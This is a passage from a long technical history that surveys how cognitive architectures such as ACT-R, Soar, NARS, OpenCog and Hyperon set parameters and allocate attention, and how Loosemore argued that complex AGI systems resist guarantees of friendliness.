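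To predict the full response times, Anderson and colleagues estimated from the data that F was 890 milliseconds and that reading the sentence and pressing a key took 597 milliseconds. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the measured times. They set S at 1.5 because that value had fitted earlier experiments of the same kind. Changing any of these three values would only shift or stretch the predictions, so the correlation doesn't depend on them.

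Anderson and colleagues report that 0.5 has become the default decay rate over many applications and that the noise stays within a narrow range. The threshold and F have varied substantially from model to model, though a formula relating the two removes some of that freedom. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that most tests of psychological models, including this one, estimate parameters after the data are collected. The modeller's choice of chunks and rules is also a kind of parameter, but such tests usually don't account for it.

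Whitehill's *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) was more critical. He found that the decay rate changed between publications without explanation, and that Anderson called activation the "log odds" of a chunk being needed without proving that the formula produces this quantity. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Whitehill also found two conflicting definitions of activation in the same book: the log odds that a chunk matches any rule, and the log odds that it matches the rule ACT-R actually uses.

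A psychologist can treat the decay rate as a measurement of human memory, but an engineer who copies its value of 0.5 into a delivery-planning program has added a fudge factor, because the rate at which people forget sentences may not suit that task.

### What Soar added

Soar began in the 1980s as a purely symbolic system. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described it in 1987 as an architecture for general intelligence. Its rules propose actions and preferences between them, for example that one is better than another. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse, creates a subgoal to resolve it and reasons about that subgoal. It can then store the result as a new rule, so it does not reach the same impasse again.

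In 2008 Laird presented major additions to this design, including numerical utilities that Soar learns from rewards, activation on items in working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and for past experiences. In 2013 Nate Derbinsky and Laird added activation to learned rules so that Soar could forget those it rarely used. Soar still uses its symbolic preferences, and the utilities help it choose when those preferences leave several actions open.

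Laird describes a "wall" in both Soar and ACT-R between what the program knows and its activation and utility numbers. The program's rules cannot read or change these numbers directly, but the program can raise a fact's activation by rehearsing it, much as a person might repeat a telephone number. Cyc's builders had done the opposite for its defaults, storing preferences between arguments as statements that a user could inspect.

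### Budgets and bags in NARS

Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to work without ever having enough knowledge or computing time. Its processing power and storage are fixed, and it must handle new questions that can arrive at any moment and be about any subject. Wang (2012), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt under these conditions.

Each item in NARS has a budget of three numbers, separate from the truth value that summarises its evidence. Priority, from 0 to 1, determines the item's chance of being used next. Durability is the share of that priority left after each re-evaluation, so a priority of 0.6 with a durability of 0.9 falls to 0.54. Quality is a longer-term estimate of how valuable the item is.

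NARS keeps its items in bags, each of which holds a fixed maximum number of items. It draws items from a bag at random, with probability proportional to their priority. If a bag contains three items with priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, NARS draws them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In a bag with a hundred items at 0.9, an item with a priority of 0.3 would have only about one chance in 300 of being drawn. When a new item arrives at a full bag, NARS discards an item with the lowest priority. Random drawing gives unpromising items an occasional turn, which they would never get if NARS always took the highest priority first.

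The whole memory is a bag of concepts, and each concept contains one bag of beliefs and another of tasks, which include questions. NARS repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs. Suppose that it believes a robin is a kind of bird, and someone asks whether a robin is a kind of animal:

1. It draws a concept, such as *robin*.
2. It draws a task from that concept, here the question.
3. It draws a belief from the same concept, here that a robin is a bird.
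4. It applies whichever inference rules fit the pair. In this case they produce a new question, whether a bird is a kind of animal.
5. It returns the concept, the task and the belief to their bags with adjusted priorities.
6. It puts the new question into the bags of the concepts it mentions.

The adjustment in step 5 depends partly on results. If a belief gives a better answer than any found so far, NARS raises the belief's priority and lowers the question's, because the question is now partly solved. NARS reports the best answer it has but never marks the question as finished, so it may report a better one later if the question keeps enough priority to stay in the bag.

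Every cycle takes roughly the same short time, however large the memory. The drawback is that the answer to a question depends on what else the program is doing. Wang accepts that NARS can process the same question differently on another occasion, because other tasks compete for time and the order in which it selects beliefs keeps changing. The program's whole run from an empty memory is still an ordinary computation that someone could in principle repeat, but nobody can predict in practice how a mature system will handle a particular question.

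### Importance as money in OpenCog

OpenCog is an open-source framework for AGI developed by Ben Goertzel and others. Its atoms include both symbols and the links between them. OpenCog's reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), attaches truth values to these atoms. A separate component, economic attention allocation, selects which atoms PLN should use. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes this component.

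Each atom holds two artificial currencies. Short-term importance represents how urgently the atom deserves processor time, and long-term importance represents how valuable it is to keep in memory. The total amount of each currency normally stays constant, so one atom can gain importance only if others, or a central fund, lose it. Activation in ACT-R has no such limit. The currencies circulate as follows:

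1. When a process such as PLN finds an atom useful, it sends the atom a stimulus. The central fund then pays the atom wages in both currencies.
2. Atoms pay rent back to the fund. Important atoms pay more, and an atom with less than a twentieth of the recent maximum pays nothing.
3. Atoms above a threshold of short-term importance form the attentional focus. A Hebbian link from A to B estimates the probability that B is in the focus if A is, and it grows stronger when both are important at the same time. (The name refers to Donald Hebb's theory that connections strengthen between brain cells that are active together.)
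4. Atoms in the focus spread some of their importance along these links.
5. OpenCog deletes a fixed percentage of the links with the lowest long-term importance.
6. If the total in circulation drifts too far from its intended range, the program adjusts the rent and taxes every atom.

For example, suppose an atom has 100 units of short-term importance, may spread at most 40% of it, and has Hebbian links of strength 0.6 to one atom and 0.2 to another. The strengths add up to 0.8, twice the limit, so OpenCog halves them. Before a final rescaling, the first neighbour receives 30 units, the second receives 10, and the original atom keeps 60.

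PLN and the attention component work in a loop. PLN chooses an inference step with a probability that depends on the short-term importance of the atoms involved. If the step increases the system's confidence in something, those atoms receive added importance as "wages" and pass some of it to related atoms. The next step is more likely to use the same group of atoms. iCog Labs has since begun reimplementing the scheme in a project called *metta-attention*.

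Ikle’ and colleagues proved that, for suitable settings, the importance values settle at a fixed point. Their proof includes the rent, the wages and the function that determines which atoms spread importance, but omits the Hebbian links along which the importance spreads. Even a full proof of stability would not show whether the stable values led PLN to useful conclusions.

They also tested the network as a memory that recalls a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It held about as many patterns as a Hopfield network (a standard neural network for this task) with the same number of nodes and links, but only when they tuned the threshold so that each pattern fitted inside the attentional focus. They suggested finding the right value by trial, because nobody had yet derived it from theory.

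### Experiments with OpenCog's attention

The first reported test of attention on standard reasoning problems was disappointing. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) used two problems familiar from research on Markov logic networks. In the smaller one, the program receives facts about which people smoke and who their friends are, and estimates each person's chance of having cancer. PLN's estimates were 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 for both Bob and Frank. A Markov logic network gave 0.75 for Edward, 0.65 for Anna, 0.50 for Bob and 0.45 for Frank. The larger problem was to sort research papers into subject categories.

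Attention allocation helped little on either problem. Harrigan and colleagues suspected it would help only if the program also had to sift through many irrelevant facts.

*Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) tested this by adding invented people to the smoking problem. Each additional smoker came with five random associates, and the new statements about smoking and friendship had fixed truth values. In each cycle, PLN took five inference steps and the attention component updated the importance values once. Conclusions that differed most from the norm, such as someone being much more likely to smoke than average, received extra importance.

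The results, averaged over 100 runs, were erratic, but once there was more than a small amount of noise, the number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions stayed within about the same range. Without attention, PLN failed to find those conclusions once there was any appreciable noise.

Attention clearly helped here, but the experiment compared it only with unguided search. A simple rule, such as preferring statements that mention the people in the question, might have worked just as well. Goertzel and colleagues also changed the attention component during the experiments. They limited the focus to 30 atoms because it sometimes grew so large that reasoning became slow. They also began adjusting the rent in every cycle because the old method was too erratic. To measure surprise, they multiplied a standard measure of difference by 10 raised to the power of that measure. They chose this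 formula because it exaggerated the gap between mildly and highly surprising conclusions, and it seemed to work. All of these choices are fudge factors by the test used for MYCIN's cut-off, since the meaning of a truth value does not determine how large the focus should be, how often to adjust the rent or how to measure surprise.

### The same beliefs, a different answer

A small example shows how importance can change a conclusion. A delivery program must decide whether a bridge is open, and it has time for only one inference. It knows that today is a weekday and that the river is in flood. It also has two rules:

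| Rule | Truth value | Importance at first | Importance after the news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On weekdays the bridge is open | 0.90 | 30 | 30 |
| When the river floods, the bridge is closed | 0.99 | 10 | 40 |

If the program always uses the more important rule, it first concludes that the bridge is open. Then it processes a news story about a flood in another country. This raises the importance of *flood*, and some of that importance spreads along a Hebbian link to the second rule. When asked again, it concludes that the bridge is closed. It has learned nothing about this bridge or river, and both truth values are unchanged.

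If the program draws rules at random in proportion to importance, as NARS draws items from a bag, the chance that it answers that the bridge is open falls from 75% to 43%. Two runs with the same beliefs and importance values may therefore give different answers. If the program had time to apply both rules, it could compare their conclusions and favour the one with stronger evidence, that the bridge is closed, whichever rule it tried first.

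Both answers follow by the rules of inference from statements the program holds. As with Cyc's defaults, stopping early can produce an answer that one more inference step would have overturned.

### The defence from limited resources

Builders of these systems argue that a reasoner with limited time needs such numbers. Ikle’ and colleagues cite Marcus Hutter's mathematical result that very simple programs could achieve arbitrarily high intelligence given enormous computing resources. They conclude that coping with limited time and memory is the central problem of AGI. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Attention Allocation*, likewise call limited resources the critical factor shaping real-world general intelligence. Helgason argues in a doctoral thesis that most AI architectures are built on the false assumption that computing resources will be sufficient, and that AGI needs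 an attention mechanism.

Strannegård, von Haugwitz and colleagues use a similar solution in *A Cognitive Architecture Based on Dual Process Theory*. They give each node in memory a vitality score that declines along a forgetting curve from psychology. The program deletes a node when its score falls below a threshold, mainly to keep the memory to a manageable size.

The argument establishes that a practical reasoner needs some form of inference control, but it doesn't justify any particular decay rate or threshold. Cost-benefit analysis is the most promising way to justify those.

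Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, supposed that a memory search goes through items in order of the probability p that the person needs them now. If considering an item has cost C and a successful retrieval has gain G, the search should stop when C is greater than pG. With a cost of 1 and a gain of 50, it should stop once p falls below 0.02. A builder can therefore calculate the retrieval threshold, provided that they can estimate p.

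To find out how past use predicts need, they examined two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of adults speaking to children, and almost five years of Anderson's email. They treated each word in a headline as a demand on a reader's memory for its meaning. The probability that a word appeared on a given day was close to the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. The odds that a word would appear were also proportional to the time since its last appearance raised to the power −0.73, so a word last seen ten days ago had about a fifth of the odds of one seen yesterday. The exponent was −0.77 for speech to children and −0.83 for the senders of Anderson's email.

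These findings support the general form of ACT-R's formula, in which frequent use raises activation and the effect of each use fades as a power of time. They do not yield the decay rate of 0.5. When Anderson and Schooler compared only items that had occurred exactly twice, the exponents ranged from 0.20 to 1.03, depending on the source and the time between the two occurrences. In their own model, each use can fade at a different rate, whereas the standard ACT-R formula applies one rate to all uses.

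Durability in NARS works differently, because an item loses a fixed share of its priority at each re-evaluation. If re-evaluations came at regular intervals, priority would decay exponentially, which fit none of Anderson and Schooler's three sources. But NARS draws low-priority items, and so re-evaluates them, less often. If the rest of the bag stays the same, an item's priority falls more and more slowly, staying roughly proportional to 1 divided by time. That is also a power function, though Wang did not derive it from data about which beliefs a program will need.

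Unlike a cost-benefit analysis, ACT-R's activation formula estimates only how likely a chunk is to be needed, not how much would be lost by failing to retrieve it. Suppose a medical program has used the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin only once, a year ago. The fact's base-level activation is about −8.6, far below that of a trivial fact used a minute ago. Yet if the chance of needing the fact is one in a thousand, and having it when needed is worth 100,000 times the cost C of considering it, then pG is 100C and the program should consider it.

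MYCIN's doctors raised the certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* because it is dangerous, so the number mixed harm with evidence. With a separate number for importance, a builder can give the disease more weight without claiming that the patient is more likely to have it.

Some researchers have proposed calculating in advance how much time each line of reasoning deserves. Wang rejects this for NARS because a new task can make the plan useless a moment later. The calculation also takes time that the program could have spent on the problem, so at some point the program has to rely on a quick estimate. Builders can measure how good such an estimate is by giving the program problems small enough to solve completely, then checking how often its early answers match the final ones.

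## From Webmind to OpenCog Hyperon

Since the 1990s, Ben Goertzel and a changing group of colleagues have worked on four successive AGI systems: Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon. Each combines logic and numerical truth values with a way of directing attention and with methods from outside logic, such as simulated evolution. Goertzel's teams wanted many additions to work together in one program, whereas MYCIN's builders made one main addition to their rules.

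### Webmind

As a university lecturer, Goertzel described the mind in several books as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that his first program based on this idea, written in 1994, used up the computer's memory and did little else. In 1997 he started again in Java and planned to spread the agents across many machines on the internet.

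The company behind Webmind received its first funding in early 1998, from the family of one of its founders. More came from readers of a *Wall Street Journal* article, a Chicago venture capital firm and a retired derivatives trader, Andy Siciliano, who became chief executive. At its largest the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

The earliest version relied on algorithms that imitated the spread of electricity in the brain. In 1999 the team moved away from these and added more specialised agents. Some evolved new concepts by a process like natural selection, some analysed numerical data, and others reasoned using ideas from NARS, whose designer, Pei Wang, was Webmind's first paid employee. The team had hoped the program would learn language from texts alone, but this worked badly, so they added databases of grammatical rules written by linguists.

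The growing variety of agents strained the code, and the Brazilian team led a rewrite of the core in late 1999 and early 2000. The developers then designed a simple world of files and directories where they could teach the program as if it were a baby. It would understand moving house, for instance, by analogy with moving a file. The company closed before they got this part working.

Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to include all the modules. It had hundreds of interacting parameters, including one for how speculative its inferences should be and half a dozen for simulated evolution. It was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. This made the parameters harder to set, because every trial took so long and testing all combinations of two settings for each of ten parameters takes 1,024 trials.

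These parameters were fudge factors in the same sense as MYCIN's cut-off, because the team had to find their values by experiment. Goertzel compared them to the concentrations of chemicals in the brain, which evolution took millions of years to tune. The comparison may be a good reason to expect a mind to need many settings, but it doesn't suggest that a company could find them quickly.

Meanwhile the company sold simpler programs. Its Market Predictor forecast financial markets from news and prices. Early tests went well, according to Goertzel, but it was almost impossible to persuade investors that any such system worked. Another product sorted documents into categories, and Goertzel put its accuracy at 98%, against 40–60% for competitors. Neither product contained all of the team's main system, the AI Engine, so their results are weak evidence for the design as a whole.

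Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001, after an overseas media company withdrew from a planned investment and part of a replacement deal fell through. The company had scheduled the AI Engine for completion in mid-2002, and Goertzel considered it three-quarters finished.

### Novamente

By June 2001 about a dozen former employees planned to sell software for analysing gene and protein data (Cognitive Bioscience, *Business Plan Executive Summary*, 2001). Goertzel, Wang, Cassio Pennachin, Andre' Senna and others also built a new general system, the Novamente Cognition Engine.

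Webmind went through its agents one after another and let each carry out its own functions. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Novamente's builders reversed this. They put all the knowledge in a shared store, the Atomspace, and had the program go through a list of processes that each worked on the atoms in the store. The processes included logical reasoning, evolutionary learning, attention allocation and a search for recurring patterns.

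Their reason was hardware. Webmind's design would have suited a machine with a separate processor for each of many thousands of agents, such as the Connection Machine that Goertzel had tried in the 1990s. Ordinary computers separate memory from processing, and they run a few processes working through a large memory more efficiently.

Every later system has kept the Atomspace. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. To record that Ann believes the bridge is open, a program can make one link for "the bridge is open" and another from Ann to that link. Webmind could represent the same things, but Goertzel found its method less clear and less elegant.

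Novamente led to research papers on individual algorithms and to what Goertzel called limited practical deployments, mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

### OpenCog and CogPrime

In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. Much of it was unfinished. Ben Goertzel (2008) told other developers in July that he and Joel Pitt were still working out the quirks of attention allocation. In August, in a mailing-list thread titled *PLN status?*, the developers discussed a programming hack that PLN, the reasoning component, relied on heavily. One option was to keep the hack temporarily while moving PLN to OpenCog. Pennachin objected that temporary hacks lasted too long, and Goertzel agreed.

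In 2013 and 2014, Goertzel and colleagues set out CogPrime, their plan for turning this software into a mind. It gave every atom a truth value and an attention value. PLN was to handle factual knowledge, an evolutionary program called MOSES was to learn procedures, and attention allocation was to guide both. In an article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Goertzel said that exact probabilistic reasoning over everything the system had observed was infeasible, so OpenCog used "numerous heuristics" alongside exact calculations. Experiments with early versions would largely determine the system's top-level goals.

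Developers used parts of OpenCog for many purposes. OpenCog's project page lists a virtual dog that played fetch, Hanson Robotics' humanoid robots Eva and Sophia, the financial company Aidiya, genomics work at MOZI and Rejuve.bio, and a system that predicted risk from clinicians' notes. In a 2021 message in the *AGI Discussion Forum* thread, Goertzel added Grace, an elder-care robot whose dialogue and control system used OpenCog. The project page gives no performance figures for any of these. It calls them "side quests" and adds that the commercial ones don't pay the bills.

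A robot may hold a conversation while using very little of a cognitive design. The robot software included Ghost, a scripted chatbot that could also take visual input and control movement. It also included OpenPsi, which combined a general system for choosing actions with a model of human psychological states. The maintainers of OpenCog's main code repository said OpenPsi mixed two unrelated ideas that still needed to be separated. They described the repository as a laboratory for combining AI systems, said it was "very far" from AGI, and declared it obsolete in 2021.

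### From truth values to Values

Truth values changed more than any other part of the Atomspace. In *Value Flows*, Linas Vepstas (2020), one of OpenCog's main developers, explains that they began as plain true or false, became probabilities, and then gained a second number for certainty. According to OpenCog's Atomspace documentation, the second number helps because probabilistic logic often approaches an answer too slowly without it. If that were the only reason for it, it would be a fudge factor. But PLN also interprets it as a measure of the evidence behind the first number, and a builder can check whether the rules treat it that way.

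Two numbers still cannot describe every kind of uncertainty, such as when a machine's temperature is usually near 20 degrees or near 80 but rarely in between. The developers therefore replaced the fixed truth value with a general container called a Value, which could hold a list of numbers, a piece of text or almost any other data. An atom can have many Values, including a truth value.

This also made the program faster. The Atomspace keeps an index of its atoms so that it can search them quickly, and every change to an atom means updating the index. Values are not in the index, so when a rain gauge's reading changes from 0.2 to 0.3, the program only has to overwrite the number.

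The drawback is that the Atomspace no longer specifies what a number means. When every atom had a truth value in a standard form, any reasoning process could read that value as a probability with a certainty attached. A general Value of 0.3 might be a probability, a rainfall measurement or a neural network's output, and the programmer has to make sure that the processes writing and reading it interpret it the same way.

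Vepstas also described Values that a formula recalculates whenever a program reads them. He warned that these could easily produce an endless loop. For example, runoff evaporates and falls as rain again, so asking for the current runoff might start a weather simulation that never stops. The developers had no general way to prevent such loops, and the feature was still experimental.

### Two verdicts on the same components

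OpenCog had a component called the attention bank for attention allocation, which means estimating which facts are worth thinking about. In 2024, OpenCog's list of current software gave Proxy Nodes as the attention bank's replacement. Proxy Nodes route data between stores, which is a much narrower task.

The list also placed PLN, the attention component, MOSES and the robot software among the project's "fossils". The 2024 page described them as educational and fun but no longer in development. By 2025 the maintainers had added that these experiments validated certain design ideas but proved "unworkable". Elsewhere the documentation attributes the end of PLN and the robot software to "various theoretical and political reasons".

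By then the project had split. Vepstas and others continued with the original Atomspace, while SingularityNET, a company founded by Goertzel, developed Hyperon. The Hyperon team planned to rewrite PLN, MOSES and attention allocation, which the older branch had abandoned. iCog Labs has published code for attention allocation. The two groups drew opposite conclusions from much the same software. Neither conclusion is based on a published comparison of the full system with and without these components, although Goertzel and others had tested attention allocation together with PLN on small problems.

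### Hyperon and MeTTa

Goertzel (2020) announced a complete rethink of OpenCog that September in *Hyperon brainstorming documents*, but had not decided whether to rewrite it completely. By 2023 he and his colleagues were describing Hyperon as mostly a ground-up rewrite. OpenCog had been hard to use and scale. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to the neural network library Torch, OpenCog was far slower than the networks, especially when they ran on graphics processors. The developers also wanted to build in newer mathematics about how different kinds of learning could work together.

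Hyperon's main addition is a programming language, MeTTa. OpenCog already had a pattern matcher, which Vepstas wrote to search the Atomspace and which gradually gained many features of a programming language. Hyperon's developers wrote a simpler matcher and moved the programming into MeTTa. If the Atomspace contains the statements "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", a MeTTa program can search for "$x is a robot", where $x stands for anything. The search finds Sophia, and the program can then produce a new expression such as "I know Sophia the robot".

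MeTTa programs are collections of atoms in the Atomspace, so one program can search or rewrite another. Potapov argued that this was the reason for having a separate language. If a builder writes an inference rule in Python, the system can run the rule but cannot reason about it. In MeTTa, a rule of PLN could be an expression with a pattern for its premises, a pattern for its conclusion and a formula for the conclusion's truth value, and the rest of the system could inspect all three. Cyc's builders had moved away from rules the system could inspect when they wrote more than a thousand special reasoners.

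Logic changed from a component into something like a library. Webmind had a reasoning module, and OpenCog had PLN as one process among several. In Hyperon, PLN is one set of rules that a programmer can write in MeTTa, and someone else can write a different logic in the same language. Greg Meredith and others have published a formal semantics for MeTTa, an exact account of what each step of a program does. This makes it possible to prove things about MeTTa programs, but it does not guarantee that their inference rules are sound, because MeTTa also lets programmers write unsound rules.

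Goertzel had concluded in the 1990s that serious AGI researchers should probably avoid designing programming languages, since so many had found after 30 years that they had worked on languages instead of AGI. He thought designing one for Hyperon was different because the team had already built several prototypes and knew what the language had to do.

In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group formed by SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, released Hyperon's first alpha version. Goertzel announced very fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, but acknowledged that work remained. Another member of the project's forum, replying to a question from Sandra (2025), listed at least two versions of the Atomspace and three MeTTa interpreters. The release was therefore mainly infrastructure for building minds, and the cognitive design still had to be added.

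### The case for several methods

Goertzel justifies this design mainly by arguing that a mind has several kinds of knowledge and that no single method handles all of them well. Logical inference suits factual knowledge, but skills and sensory impressions need other kinds of learning. When one method gets stuck, another may be able to continue, which Goertzel and colleagues call cognitive synergy. They say the human brain does something similar when it translates a problem from one kind of memory to another.

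In Webmind's design, agents resembling neural networks would find loose associations to guide what the reasoning module tried. Simulated evolution would produce new concepts, and reasoning would evaluate them. The methods would make up for each other's weaknesses. For instance, logic is slow without guidance, and loose associations are often wrong.

The 2023 paper argues that simple designs, including large language models and anything centred on them, will not reach human-level intelligence. Goertzel's team has since made more use of these models. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* presents an agent that combines language models with Hyperon's symbolic reasoning and whose core is about 200 lines of MeTTa. Goertzel (2026) says in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that the symbolic part gives the agents more long-term memory and a stronger sense of self than ordinary coding agents have. His broader design,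 PRIMUS, still includes probabilistic logic, economic attention and evolutionary learning.

Different problems plausibly need different methods, but it is harder to show that these particular methods help one another more than they interfere. OpenCog's 2016 experiment with PLN and attention supports that claim in one small case, though the only comparison was with unguided search.

Goertzel also thinks that some abilities may appear only when the whole design is in place. Twenty mechanisms together might perform far better than any nineteen of them. If so, poor results from an incomplete system are no evidence against the complete one, and a builder could use this excuse to defend the design indefinitely. Goertzel limits the excuse by saying that a good mechanism should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added, even if it makes others slightly worse.

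### Restarts and missing tests

Critics have long noticed the gap between plans and results. The blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008) notes that Goertzel promised to put a Webmind prototype on public view in mid-1997, and reports that the one surviving online demonstration had become a spam site about investing. It asks whether he was simply years ahead of the computing power he needed.

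A more serious objection is that the teams kept restarting before testing what they had built. Webmind Inc. closed when its developers were about to start teaching the program. Novamente's builders reorganised the software around the Atomspace, and Hyperon's builders replaced most of OpenCog's code while its main cognitive components were still experimental. After each restart, developers had to rebuild reasoning and attention before they could study how the two worked together.

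The teams had good reasons to rewrite the software, though. Webmind ran out of money, its design suited hardware that few people had, and OpenCog was too slow to work well with neural networks. The teams also reused the Atomspace and several of the algorithms rather than starting from nothing each time. But the rewrites left the cognitive theory as untested as before.

At a conference in 2026, Goertzel met many people who were asking AI agents to turn dozens of research papers, including his own, into a single AGI program. He warned, much as a critic might, that a component that works in a small test always needs a lot of fiddling before it works at full scale, and that doing this for dozens of components at once is intractable. Webmind's developers had the same difficulty with their hundreds of parameters in 2001.

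His remedy is to add one mechanism at a time to a working system, measure its effect, tune it, and then keep or reject it. For three mechanisms, he suggests testing all eight combinations, from none to all three, which would separate each one's effect from their interactions. The number of tests grows quickly, and twenty mechanisms have more than a million combinations. He also wants to compare the system with narrow programs built for each test.

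When his team started planning this in August 2026, they realised they did not yet have the tests. By contrast, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) could draw on independent results when it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the following month. That model had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Goertzel, who leads the AGI Society, predicted in a 2026 debate with Shapira that AGI would arrive in 2029.

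Goertzel's team has proposed mazes, simulated societies, mathematical proofs and robot tasks as tests for its system. He wants evidence that the system's weakest abilities improve, that the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems, and that removing a mechanism makes the gains disappear. One impressive demonstration or success on a narrow benchmark would not be enough. By that standard, neither Webmind's document classifier nor OpenCog's robots are evidence that the general design works.

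## Loosemore's argument that the additions remove guarantees

Goertzel's teams had to find out by experiment how their components behaved together. Richard Loosemore, who later worked at Wells College, thought that anyone building a general intelligence would face the same problem. He argued that nobody can predict how a complete AGI will behave from the rules of its parts, so proofs about those rules reveal little about the finished machine.

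Loosemore made the argument on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) attacked plans to build an AGI around Bayes' theorem and to guarantee that it would be friendly to people. Later writings extended the attack to logic-based designs in general.

### The argument in five steps

1. An AGI has to learn its own concepts, connect them to the world and act there. This takes many parts that interact and adapt.
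2. When many such parts interact, it is usually impossible to derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules that the parts follow.
3. Logic and probability theory, as AGI designers use them, are rules for the parts.
4. Proofs about the logic therefore do not carry over to the whole system.
5. Nobody can therefore guarantee how the finished system will behave.

The second step comes from research on systems of many simple parts that exchange signals and adapt. Loosemore says that most of these systems behave chaotically and that others quickly get stuck in one state. A few settle into orderly patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules the parts follow. He calls only these few "complex".

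Loosemore accepted that the core of a Bayesian design could be perfectly predictable, as a designer might argue from Bayes' theorem. He expected trouble from the machinery around the core, which has to learn new concepts and connect them to objects that the system sees and handles. Such a system might work well on a few facts that a programmer had carefully prepared, then gradually stop working. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where the first few fit but the pattern cannot continue.

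In a postscript, Loosemore wrote that a Bayesian AGI need not be complex in this sense, although there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be. He also limited his claim of impossibility to an absolute guarantee of friendliness, and considered other signs of friendliness a different matter.

The first step of Loosemore's argument fits some additions much better than others. MYCIN's certainty factors stayed fixed while the program ran, and anyone could calculate the formulas' results. In OpenCog, by contrast, atoms pass importance to one another along links that also keep changing, and the developers had to cap the attentional focus after seeing how it behaved. Loosemore's argument therefore gives more reason to worry about activation and attention than about truth values.

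### Conway's Life

Loosemore's main example of a complex system is the Game of Life, a game without players that the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

These rules produce shapes that nobody would guess from reading the rules. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider gun sends out an endless stream of gliders. Loosemore asks for a set of equations that would derive descriptions of all such regular forms from the rules, and says it will never be found because it does not exist.

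He is right that no general method can predict Life. People have designed patterns in Life that can carry out any computation, so Turing's result about halting applies to it. No procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

Yet some things about Life are easy to prove. Checking the glider's four steps by hand is enough to prove that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will travel forever. Other proofs cover every pattern, even those too complex for anyone to predict. For example, changing one cell can affect only that cell and its eight neighbours at the next step, so it cannot affect a cell ten columns away in fewer than ten steps.

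Therefore, even if a system's regularities usually can't be derived, it doesn't follow that no guarantee is possible. Loosemore asks for a formula that yields all of a system's regularities, but a guarantee only has to cover one chosen property. Builders can also choose a design that makes that property easy to prove. Most arrangements of steel beams would collapse, but engineers can still design a bridge and calculate how much load it can bear.

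Loosemore's argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a builder cannot assume a guarantee about the logic also covers the whole system. Each guarantee must be proved separately for that system. Some do carry over. For example, a program stays sound if it only changes the order in which it applies sound, monotonic rules. Friendliness is much harder to guarantee, because it concerns people as well as the program, and nobody has defined it as exactly as "ten columns away".

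Loosemore insisted that AGI is possible by other routes. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, start from a similar premise but conclude that human-level AI is impossible. They argue that intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically so that they run on a computer. Unpredictability alone does not establish their conclusion, because the Game of Life is unpredictable and runs on any home computer.

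### Epicycles and ideal reasoning

The ancient astronomer Ptolemy described each planet as moving around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. With enough circles, this method can closely match almost any path, so a good match is weak evidence that planets really move that way. Loosemore accused Bayesian AI researchers of the same mistake. He argued that they took a formalism that approximately described intelligent behaviour for the mechanism that produces it, and that they could add to the formalism whenever it failed.

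Loosemore's opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was working on how to guarantee friendly AI. Yudkowsky agreed that real intelligence has subtleties missing from standard Bayesian decision theory, but said that the theory can describe far more than beginners think. He bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties, he could describe how AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, would handle them with infinite computing power. AIXI weighs every computable theory of its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Loosemore answered that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same offer with infinitely many epicycles.

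The comparison is flawed because theories differ from standards. Ptolemy's circles were a wrong theory of how planets move. A standard for good reasoning doesn't become wrong because a brain or a program reaches its answers in some other way. It can also be useful, as when Heckerman used Bayes' theorem to check MYCIN's revised formula.

Loosemore's objection is much stronger against anyone who treats AIXI as a design rather than a standard. AIXI assumes infinite computing power, which removes the limits on time and memory that led builders to add cut-offs and attention. A proof about AIXI therefore guarantees nothing about a program that has to stop after ten seconds.

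### Hard problems or tangled parts

In 2007 Loosemore published a fuller version of the argument. He concluded that researchers should stop spending years on single designs that they justify by mathematics, and instead build and test many systems to discover how the rules of the parts affect the behaviour of the whole.

A critic replied in 2008 that unpredictability comes from the problems being solved. A planning program, for example, has to search a huge number of possible plans. If its designers could predict the best plan from the program's rules, they wouldn't need the program. A logical approach to a hard problem should therefore produce unpredictable results, and they do not count against it.

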